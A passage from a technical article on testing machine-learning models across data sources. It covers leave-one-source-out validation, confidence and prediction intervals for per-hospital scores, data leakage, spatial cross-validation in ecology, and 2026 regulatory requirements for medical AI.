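None of these methods can detect a change in the relation between input and label if the inputs stay the same, as the impossibility results described earlier imply. Suppose two hospitals have identical collections of images, but doctors at the second count a borderline condition as disease and those at the first do not. If the condition appears in 10% of images and a model always labels those images healthy, its accuracy is 10 points lower at the second hospital. Yet its answers, its confidence and its agreement with other models are the same at both. CLIP's predictions are also the same, so using it as an outside reference doesn't reveal the drop either.

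An agreement line can fit perfectly even when accuracy falls sharply. If a new source swaps the two labels in the symmetric Gaussian model, every pair of classifiers agrees as often as on the original source, so the method predicts no loss of accuracy. But a classifier with 90% accuracy on the original source has only 10% on the new one. The theory of agreement lines excludes this case by assuming that the signal keeps its direction.

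Estimation methods therefore have to assume that something has stayed the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that they commonly assume the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) instead allows inputs and labels to change together, but only through a few features, and reports 30–70% better error estimates than earlier methods.

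In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the impossibility results for systems that list several possible labels, such as three possible diagnoses, so that the list usually contains the right one. Two new sources can have identical inputs but need different lists, and any rule that is reliable for both without using labels must give unnecessarily long lists for one of them. They also calculate how many labels from the new source are enough to shorten the lists safely. With ten classes, a target of including the right label 90% of the time in every class, and 95% confidence overall, their procedure needs at least 57 labelled examples of each class before it can start ruling out labels for all ten.

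## How to build a cross-source test and read its result

A developer who has labelled data from several sources can measure performance on new sources instead of estimating it. The usual method is leave-one-source-out, which medical statisticians call internal-external cross-validation. Information from the held-out source often leaks into training, and readers often draw firmer conclusions than a few scores can support.

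### The procedure

Suppose a developer has labelled images from six hospitals and ten candidate settings for a training method, such as different learning rates.

1. Set aside all the data from one hospital.
2. Choose the settings using only the other five. For each candidate, train on four of the five, score the model on the fifth, repeat until each of the five has had a turn, and average the scores. This is the inner loop.
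3. Train a model with the best settings on all five hospitals.
4. Score that model once on the hospital from step 1.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for each of the other hospitals, which gives six scores.
6. Choose settings in the same way using all six hospitals, and train the final model on all of them.

The six scores take 306 training runs, and the final model takes another 61. Step 2 needs fewer runs if you train on all five hospitals at once and compare the settings on a random sample of images held out from those five. The six scores then take 60 runs.

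Any step that depends on data belongs inside the loop, including scaling the inputs, selecting variables and setting the threshold for a positive result. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for medical researchers, advises them to build each model on the remaining sources with all the same steps they use on the full data. If a developer selected variables using all six hospitals before starting the loop, each hospital's data would have influenced the model later tested on it.

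The six scores come from six models, none of which is the final one, so their average describes how well the training procedure works at a new hospital. Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, proved that this average is unbiased for models trained on one source fewer than the developer has, if the sources are independent draws from one population. The final model trains on all the sources, so the average tends to slightly underestimate its performance. In an experiment with Amazon reviews from ten product categories, a simple classifier's error on a new category fell between the leave-one-source-out estimate, which was too high, and the random cross-validation estimate, which was too low. With more reviews per category, the leave-one-source-out estimate approached the true error, while the random cross-validation estimate leveled off below it.

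### How validation data can change the winner

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measures how much the choice of settings matters. It introduces DomainBed, a common test bench for training methods meant to work on new sources, and compares nine methods on seven image datasets. The study tried 20 random settings for each pairing of method and held-out source and repeated the process three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

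They chose the settings in three ways: by accuracy on validation images from the training sources, by an inner loop like the one above, and by accuracy on images from the held-out source itself. They call the third method an oracle and don't consider it valid for benchmarking, because it uses labels that should be unavailable. The table compares ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all training images, with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every source. The figures are percent accuracy on held-out sources.

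| | Validation on training sources | Inner loop | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST, ordinary training | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| ColoredMNIST, IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| Seven datasets, ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Seven datasets, IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Rank of IRM among nine methods | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Tuning IRM with the oracle but ordinary training without it would give IRM an 18-point lead on ColoredMNIST. When both are tuned on the training sources, IRM is 0.2 points behind. IRM ranks second under the oracle only because of ColoredMNIST, and it trails ordinary training by 1.8 points on the other six datasets. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than a point under any of the three ways of tuning.

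The inner loop produced worse settings than validation on the training sources did. For ordinary training, the difference averaged 3.2 points across all seven datasets, but about four fifths of that came from ColoredMNIST, and the average across the other six was 0.8 points. ColoredMNIST has only three sources, so after one is held out, each model in the inner loop trains on a single source. Settings that suit that model may not suit one trained on two sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't conclude that validation on the training sources is the right method, and a developer with many sources has less reason to avoid the inner loop. Either method is legitimate if the developer chooses it beforehand and doesn't use the held-out source to choose settings.

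A developer with enough sources can also reserve some for choosing settings. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic changes of source, does this for wildlife photographs by taking the training, validation and test images from separate sets of cameras.

### What six scores can support

Suppose the six hospitals give accuracies of 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.88, 0.70 and 0.84. The mean *m* is 0.83 and the standard deviation *s* is 0.071. With *K* sources, the usual 95% intervals are

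average over all such hospitals: *m* ± *t* × *s* / √*K*

the next hospital: *m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*K*)

where *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom and is 2.57 for six sources. The first interval runs from 0.76 to 0.91. The second, called a prediction interval, runs from 0.64 to 1.03, or to 1.00 because no accuracy can be higher. A company that plans to sell to hundreds of hospitals may care most about the first. A single hospital deciding whether to buy needs the second, which allows for anything from a poor system to a perfect one.

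More images from the same six hospitals would hardly help. If each score rests on 1,000 images, even unlimited images would lower *s* only from 0.071 to about 0.070. Treating all 6,000 images as independent gives an interval of 0.82 to 0.84, which is about eight times too narrow for a statement about hospitals in general. With 60 hospitals and the same spread, the interval for the average would run from 0.81 to 0.85. The interval for the next hospital would still run from 0.69 to 0.98, because hospitals differ.

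With only six sources, the estimate of the spread is also unreliable. Without the fifth hospital, the prediction interval would have been 0.76 to 0.96, which excludes that hospital's result of 0.70.

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) studies the same limit for training: how many sources a developer must sample to learn a model whose error is acceptable on nearly every source, seen or unseen. Extra examples from the sources already sampled cannot make up for sampling too few sources. The number required depends on the size of the largest group of sources in which, for any subset, some allowed model does well on exactly that subset and badly on the rest of the group. For models with VC dimension *d*, that size is at most on the order of *d* log(1/α), where α is the gap between doing well and doing badly.

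A finished model that fails at 39% of hospitals still has a 5% chance of passing at all six hospitals in a random sample. To rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence, a developer would need 29 passes in a row. Few studies have that many sources, though some that use medical records do. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a study of heart failure prediction that drew on 871,687 people from 225 general practices.

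### Approximations behind the intervals

A symmetric formula fits poorly near the maximum score, which is why the prediction interval's upper end is impossible. Doing the same calculation on log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and converting back gives an interval of 0.59 to 0.95. The lower end changes by 0.05, so the second decimal of either interval isn't reliable.

The formula also treats all the variation between scores as real differences between hospitals. That is nearly true with 1,000 images from each hospital, but with 50, sampling noise alone would account for more than half of the variance. Medical researchers use random-effects meta-analysis to estimate how much sources differ beyond what chance would produce. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications*, a study of emergency abdominal surgery, used it to calculate prediction intervals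 for a new centre. To keep the estimates stable, the researchers held out only the seven of their 11 centres that had at least 50 patients. The estimated spread therefore leaves out small centres, which may differ from large ones.

A model's average result across sources can look good even when its results vary widely between them. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg that researchers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, the model predicted 1.02 times as many cases as were observed, with a 95% interval for that average of 0.79 to 1.32. If the studies carried roughly equal weight and most of the variation between them was not due to chance, the ratio in a new study could be anywhere from below 0.5 to above 2.

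The hardest problem is that the six scores aren't independent. Any two of the six models share four of their five training hospitals. Geras and Sutton break down the variance of the average error, for *K* sources with *M* examples each, as

(1/*K*²*M*) Σσ²ₖ + ((*M* − 1)/*K*²*M*) Σωₖ + (1/*K*²) Σγₖₗ

Here σ²ₖ is the variance of the error on one example from source *k*, ωₖ is the covariance between errors on two examples from that source, and γₖₗ is the covariance between errors on examples from two different sources. They proved that no unbiased estimator of this variance exists. Bengio and Grandvalet had proved the same for ordinary cross-validation in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, and warned that naive estimates can be far too small.

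Geras and Sutton offer better estimators of a different variance, which describes how much the average would change if someone collected new reviews from the same product categories. One estimator they reject as far too large equals *s*²/*K*, the square of the standard error in the hospital example. It is too large for their purpose because it includes the differences between sources, but a developer asking about new hospitals needs to include those differences. This estimator still omits the average of the γ terms. Geras and Sutton report that these terms are almost always positive in practice unless there are few examples per source, so the interval for the average is probably somewhat too narrow.

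### What to report

If a developer reports the score for every source, readers can calculate any summary they need. An average alone doesn't show how much the scores differ between sources. Dwork and colleagues point out that an average error of 25% could come from a model that is perfect on three quarters of sources and wrong about every example on the rest.

The next table extends the example with a second model, B, and a reference described below.

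| Hospital | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Model B | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| B minus A | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Reference for A | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Model A's **worst-source score** is 0.70. This score matters most when a failure at any source is unacceptable, and it can be far below the average. On a toxic-comment detection task, *WILDS* reports 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% for the group of comments with the lowest accuracy. Chance also lowers the minimum. If all six hospitals had a true accuracy of 0.83 and supplied 50 images each, the lowest score would still average about 0.76. When a dataset has many small sources, a low percentile varies less by chance than the minimum, and *WILDS* uses the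 10th percentile for product reviewers.

**Paired differences.** Model B scores higher at every hospital, even though the intervals for the two models' averages overlap almost completely. Subtracting the scores hospital by hospital removes the variation that both models share. The average gain is 0.02, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.03, and the interval for the gain at the next hospital is about −0.005 to 0.045. Six sources can therefore be too few to estimate each model's average score precisely but still enough to show a gain, if the gain is consistent.

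An average gain can hide a large gain on one source and a large loss on another. *MASH-Bench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) pooled four American databases of mass shootings and trained models to sort incidents by severity, defined by the number of victims. One method, DANN, trains a network to find features that don't reveal the source. Compared with the standard model, the share of the most severe incidents it found was 28 percentage points higher in one database and 22 points lower in another. The average gain over all four was about 1 point, with a 95% interval of −7 to +9. The 28-point gain was of little use because it came from flagging most incidents in that database, and only about 0.2% of those flags were correct. The interval reflects variation between model configurations, not between databases, so it can't be used to predict the gain on a fifth database.

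To check whether a low score at a new hospital comes from harder examples, a developer can train a second model, the reference, on a mixture that includes some of that hospital's data, then test both models on the rest. The total amount of training data should stay the same. In the table, model A scores lowest at hospital 5, but the reference scores only 0.74 there, so the change of source lowered A's score by 4 points. At hospital 3, where A scores higher, at 0.82, the change lowered its score by 9 points.

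Where the data allow, *WILDS* tests two models on the same data from the new source, one trained without that source and one trained with some of it. A model that finds heads of wheat in photographs scored 49.6% on countries absent from training and 63.3% when training included some images from them. Comparing scores between the new and original countries would have mixed the effect of changing source with differences in difficulty, because wheat grows more densely in some regions and the heads are harder to separate. For tumour detection on Camelyon17, *WILDS* compares the score with that from the hospitals used in training, so harder slides could account for some of the reported drop from 93.2% to 70.3%.

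*REVELIO* (2025) tested a system that estimates how demanding a task is for the person doing it. The researchers left each target task out of both training and the choice of settings, then compared the resulting model with one trained on that task. AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.09 on a memory test and two video games, but by 0.47 or more on driving. Since AUC can't exceed 1, the transferred model scored at most 0.53 on driving, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An average of the four drops would overstate the loss on the first three tasks and understate it on driving.

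A low reference score doesn't necessarily mean the task itself is hard, because the new source's labels may be inconsistent or the reference may have had too few examples to learn from. For predicted risks, a developer can also check how similar the patients are to one another, since similar patients are harder to rank. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding around the brain, does this by comparing each patient group's observed score with the score expected from the model's own predictions.

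### Sources that aren't separate

Databases can share an origin, in which case holding one out removes little from the training data. Sharma and Sharma's mass-shooting study uses three curated databases and the much larger Gun Violence Archive. When each database was held out, the best models found 68% to 89% of the most severe incidents in the curated databases, but 20% in the archive. However, 90.5% of the incidents in the Kaggle database exactly match one in Stanford's by year, deaths and injuries, so they stayed in the training data when Kaggle was held out. Sharma and Sharma found this overlap and regard the archive as the clearest test of transfer.

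The remedy is to merge related databases before counting sources. Leinonen and colleagues started with eight usable collections of electrocardiograms and merged those with a common origin, which left the five sources described earlier. They dropped a ninth collection because its 74 recordings lasted half an hour each, while most recordings in the other collections lasted seconds.

Individual duplicates are easier to miss. Leinonen and colleagues found 132 recordings with identical data in the one source that listed patient numbers, but couldn't check for repeated patients in the others. Benchmark designers sometimes create duplicates on purpose. In the usual version of Rotated MNIST, every source contains the same 1,000 handwritten digits, rotated by different angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data and gave each source its own digits.

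### Missing classes and missing information

The tree study scored only species that the model could learn from other datasets. Leinonen and colleagues kept only diagnoses with at least 50 examples in at least four of the five sources, and left a diagnosis out of the average for any source that lacked it. These exclusions are reasonable, but they mean that scores for different sources average over different diagnoses. They also make the test easier than real use, where a new hospital may have patients with a condition the model has never seen. A developer should list the excluded classes and how common they are.

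Rare classes cause a related problem. Only 2 or 11 of the archive's 6,162 incidents count as most severe, depending on the definition. The 20% success rate on these incidents has a standard deviation of 45 points over five training runs, the spread you get when one run flags all of them and the other four flag none. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a typical run transfers.

The archive also lacks five of the fields that the models use, including the attacker's age and the type of place. When Sharma and Sharma removed those fields from all four databases, the models found none of the most severe incidents in the curated databases. Missing fields alone can therefore cause a failure like the one on the archive, so the archive result doesn't show how the models would perform on a new database with complete records.

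Making sources match can also leak information. One of the electrocardiogram sources didn't record normal heart rhythm as a separate label for patients with other abnormalities. Leinonen and colleagues filled in the missing labels with a model trained on the other sources' labels. When that source is held out, some of the labels used to score the model come from patterns in the training sources, which could make transfer look better than it is.

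### Repeated use of the held-out source

Repeatedly tuning a model on a held-out source inflates its score on that source, as with any test set. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring version will seem, on average, about 1.9 points better than it is. The best scores in the mass-shooting study are inflated in this way because each is the highest that several configurations reached on the held-out database. Sharma and Sharma say that these maxima are descriptive and not unbiased estimates.

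Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much choosing settings on the test source inflates the score, compared with choosing them on the training sources. On NICO++, a collection of photographs grouped by surroundings such as grass or water, the inflation was 1.26 points for one set of test sources and 0.49 for another. It fell to 0.72 and 0.10 points when the same settings had to be used for three test sources. Using the same settings for several sources is also closer to real use, since a company usually ships one model to all its customers.

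They also found signs of domain contamination from pretraining. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, a network pretrained on ImageNet labels scored 67.9% when they retrained only its last layer and 65.5% when they retrained all of it. Much of its success on new styles therefore came from ImageNet rather than the training sources. When they pretrained without labels and used several test sources where possible, one of the ten methods rose from seventh place to second and another fell from third to eighth.

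A developer can limit such problems by writing down which settings and scores to compare before looking at any held-out result, and by recording each time they look at one afterward. If the budget allows, they should also leave one source unused until all the choices are final. Its score will be a single sample, with all the uncertainty of the prediction interval, but no earlier decision will have inflated it.

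## When cross-source tests should be the standard

Developers usually claim that a system can do a task, not that it does well on a particular dataset. A company might sell software for finding tumours, and few customers would buy it if it worked only on slides from the five hospitals that supplied its data. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, contrast such software with a thermometer, which works by universal rules of physics. A manufacturer can test a thermometer in one room and sell it anywhere. A tumour detector follows rules it learned from particular slides, and nobody knows in advance which of those rules will hold on slides from elsewhere.

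Tests on whole held-out sources should be the default for any claim about a task, because such a claim covers every source where the task occurs. A developer with data from only one source can't separate the task from that source's equipment, patients and labelling habits, and most users' data come from a different source. A developer who relies on an ordinary held-out test should have to justify that choice. Futoma and colleagues criticise the demand that every medical system transfer to new institutions, but they accept that checking whether a model does so requires data from several centres.

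### Choosing among models

A held-out test might seem to be enough for a developer who only wants to pick the best model, because in many image benchmarks, models keep their order on new data even when all their scores fall.

Held-out scores are enough for a first filter. A team with 50 candidate networks can usually use them to drop the weakest, but they are much less reliable for ranking the closely matched finalists. In the capsule endoscopy study, the home ranking predicted the German ranking far better than it predicted the Delhi ranking. Hanson and Jha conclude that researchers should report how stable a ranking is across datasets rather than the highest score on one of them.

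A ranking can also carry over to a new source because both sources contain the same shortcut, like the chest tubes in the X-rays described earlier. Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough to use.

### Systems that never leave home

Many useful systems don't need to transfer. Futoma and colleagues imagine that hospital A builds a system to predict which patients will catch a contagious gut infection. It works well there but fails at hospital B, which lacks hospital A's programme for limiting antibiotic use. That failure is no reason for hospital A to stop using it. They add that a system designed to work everywhere may do worse at each site than one that exploits local practice. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of intensive care, offers some support for this. It found that simple models trained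 only on local data often outperformed complex ones trained elsewhere.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, would test at every site instead:

1. Run the model on the hospital's past records.
2. Run it on current patients in silent mode, which means recording its predictions without acting on them, and compare them with what happened.
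3. Fine-tune the model on the data from the silent phase.
4. Put it into use, and repeat the test regularly as patients and practices change.

The hospital can't also use the data from step 3 to test the fine-tuned model, so it needs a second silent phase before step 4.

Local tests can measure things an outside dataset can't, such as whether staff act on the predictions and whether the system disrupts their work. They are the right standard for a hospital that uses its own system. But a vendor can't leave all the testing to its customers. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster et al., 2023) cites a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If 2% of patients have the condition, that takes 5,000 to 10,000 patient records. A small hospital may need years to collect that many, and until then it has to rely on results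 from other hospitals to decide whether the system is worth trying.

A model can also pass a local test for the wrong reasons. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that had an AUC of 0.78 on a random split. When its researchers matched patients on age, sex, pain and similar characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The network added almost nothing to the information already in the hospital's records, and its score could fall sharply if the hospital bought new scanners.

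### What one external test can prove

Even a good result at an outside hospital covers only one place and one period. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They cite a model that predicts deaths among COVID-19 patients, which researchers tested on 24 patient groups from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths was even harder to predict, and in a new group it could range from about a quarter of the predicted number to almost double it.

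Predictions can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its estimates with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. At the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Its AUC showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

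These results are good reasons not to call a model "validated" after one external test, but they don't justify going back to the held-out test, which covers even less. A single external test can still refute the claim that a model works everywhere, if the model clearly fails it.

Some journals require a paper on a new model to include an external validation. Van Calster and colleagues also question this rule, since authors may report only a favourable validation. If a developer could choose the best of four patient groups that varied as much as those in the COVID-19 study, the published AUC would average about 0.83 instead of 0.77. Requiring authors to report every source they tested would remove most of this advantage. Van Calster and colleagues themselves recommend holding out each location in turn during development, testing promising models in many settings, and running a local test before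 use.

### When the held-out source is too foreign

Holding out whole sources can make a test harder than real use, and ecologists disagree about how often it does. To map forest biomass (roughly, the weight of the trees), some ecologists estimate it at every point from satellite images, climate data and measurements from a limited number of field plots. A random split puts plots near the test plots into the training data, and nearby plots tend to be alike. Spatial cross-validation holds out whole areas instead.

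In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) tried both kinds of test on forests in central Africa. They grouped field data on 11.8 million trees into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares.

| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 areas, each held out in turn | 0.14 | 77.5 |
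| Always predicting the average | – | 82 |

They also removed all training squares within a chosen distance of each test square. R² fell from 0.50 with no gap to about 0.15 with a 50 km gap and almost zero beyond 100 km. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well at every distance. The satellite and climate data therefore seem to have helped mainly by identifying where each square was.

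Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that a map's accuracy is an average over all its points, many of which may lie close to a field plot. A test that leaves out those nearby points measures accuracy only on the hardest parts of the map. To show this, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth. They drew 500 training points from it, repeated this 500 times for each of three layouts, and compared each method's estimate of the error with the true error over the whole map. Spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in every layout. The random split was nearly unbiased when the points were spread out, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered.

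The plots in central Africa were clustered too, so the results for well-spread points don't settle the original case. A year later, the same four researchers and a colleague copied the arrangement of Ploton and colleagues' data, including its large gaps, onto a map of western Europe (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022, *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*). For biomass, holding out areas this time came closest to the true error, slightly underestimating it, while a random split was far too optimistic.

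Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment with more layouts, including one with no training points in the region to be mapped. Together, the three simulation studies give a fairly consistent picture of how each method estimates a map's error:

| Where the training points lie | Random split | Whole areas held out |
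|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly or at random | About right | Too high |
| In clusters, without large gaps | Too low | Too high |
| In clusters with large gaps, as in central Africa | Far too low | Closest, but slightly too low |
| Outside the mapped region | Too low | Too low |

Linnenbrink and colleagues propose measuring how far each point on the map is from its nearest training point, then choosing splits in which the test points are about as far from the remaining training points. This method gave reliable estimates in every layout except the last, where no split of the training data could simulate the unfamiliar region. They therefore advise mapmakers to limit both the map and its accuracy figure to places with conditions similar to those in the training data.

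All these researchers agree that the ideal is to measure a fresh random sample of places on the map. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy, even if some of the places are close to the training plots. The equivalent for a medical system would be to label a random sample of the cases it is used on.

The same reasoning applies to hospitals. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time at hospitals that supplied training data and 80% of the time at others. If 90% of its future patients go to hospitals in the first group, its overall accuracy will be 93.5%, and the cross-source score would be much too low. If only 10% do, its accuracy will be 81.5%, and the score from a random split would be much too high. A developer who knows the mix can report both scores and weight them by it. Most developers who plan to sell to new customers are much closer to the second case.

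A held-out source can also be unusual in ways unrelated to its distance from the training data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on data from clinical trials. About a third of that fall occurred because trial patients resemble one another more than ordinary patients do, which makes them harder to rank.

### Too few labelled sources

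Many fields lack the data for cross-source tests. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Predictive Healthcare*, developers built many health models from a single centre's records, and most of the reviewed studies named the lack of external generalisability as a major concern.

A same-source score isn't evidence about other sources, even when a developer can't get data from them. In that case, the developer should make a narrower claim, such as that the model works on new patients at the hospital that supplied the data.

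Testing on a new source also takes far fewer labels than training on one. With 200 independent labelled images from an outside laboratory, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about ±5 points, which is small enough to detect a loss of 15 points but not a loss of 2. A developer with data from only one laboratory can at least hold out all images from some days or microscopes, since a change of day alone multiplied the error of the protein classifier described earlier.

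When errors are dangerous, a shortage of data from other sources is a poor reason to skip cross-source tests. If nobody tests a medical system at a second hospital before its release, the first hospitals to use it will in effect be testing it on their patients.

### What the rules ask for in 2026

Current rules more often require representative data than tests on held-out sources. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be "relevant" and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also account for the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions for use. The Act phases in these duties by type of system.

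Neither article specifies how to split the data. A developer could pool records from ten countries, split them at random and argue that the test set was representative. Scores for each held-out country would be much better evidence that the declared accuracy holds in all ten.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In non-binding principles published in 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators advised developers to consider patients, data acquisition and sites when keeping training and test data independent. The FDA has since begun to change its approach to software. In January 2026, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). It also issued new guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, but this didn't expressly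 change how the agency treats AI, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026).

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It outlines benchmarking and then clinical confirmation before a device reaches patients, followed by monitoring in use. The site of the clinical confirmation would matter a great deal, since a study at the developer's partner hospital would reveal little about other hospitals. The paper sets no current requirements (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Firmer rules may follow, because AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

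TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, covers what authors report, not which tests they run, so authors who tested a model at only one hospital can comply by saying so. The items to report include how the evaluation data differ from the development data, and whether and how the authors measured differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals.

Futoma and colleagues report that many medical journals require results from an external group of patients, and they cite guides by the editors of *Radiology* and of several critical-care journals. In imaging contests, the organisers decide what counts as new data. The Delhi hospital that supplied the Capsule Vision 2024 test set also supplied some of the training images of ulcers and worms, so the test wasn't fully external for those two classes. The final round of the 2018 Data Science Bowl, which drew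 on many experiments, was better evidence that a method works across laboratories.

### Which test for which claim

A developer can choose a test by asking what claim it needs to support, where people will use the system, how much harm an error would do, and which labelled sources are available. The table applies these questions to common cases.

| Claim | Place of use | Stakes | Labelled sources | Test |
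|---|---|---|---|---|
| These are the most promising of 50 models | Not yet decided | Low | One | Held-out test, split by patient or slide, to make a shortlist |
| Method B beats method A at this task | Other researchers' data | Low to moderate | Three or more | Leave-one-source-out, with the gain reported for every source |
| This downloaded model can outline our cells | One laboratory that checks the results by eye | Low | None | A trial on a few dozen of the laboratory's own images, with a person checking the outlines |
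| Our system works here | The hospital that built it | High | Its own records | A test on later patients, then silent mode, repeated regularly |
| This system will work at your hospital | One named new site | High | Several, plus some labels from the site | Leave-one-source-out to decide whether a trial is worthwhile, then a silent trial at the site before use |
| This system works at hospitals in general | Many new sites | High | Many | External tests of the frozen model at many sites, with every score and a prediction interval, then local tests and monitoring |
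| This system works at hospitals in general | Many new sites | High | One or two | No available test can support this claim, so the developer should narrow it or collect labels at more sites |
| This map or service is accurate on average | A known mix of familiar and new places | Any | Varies | A random sample of the places or cases in use, or else splits that imitate the mix |
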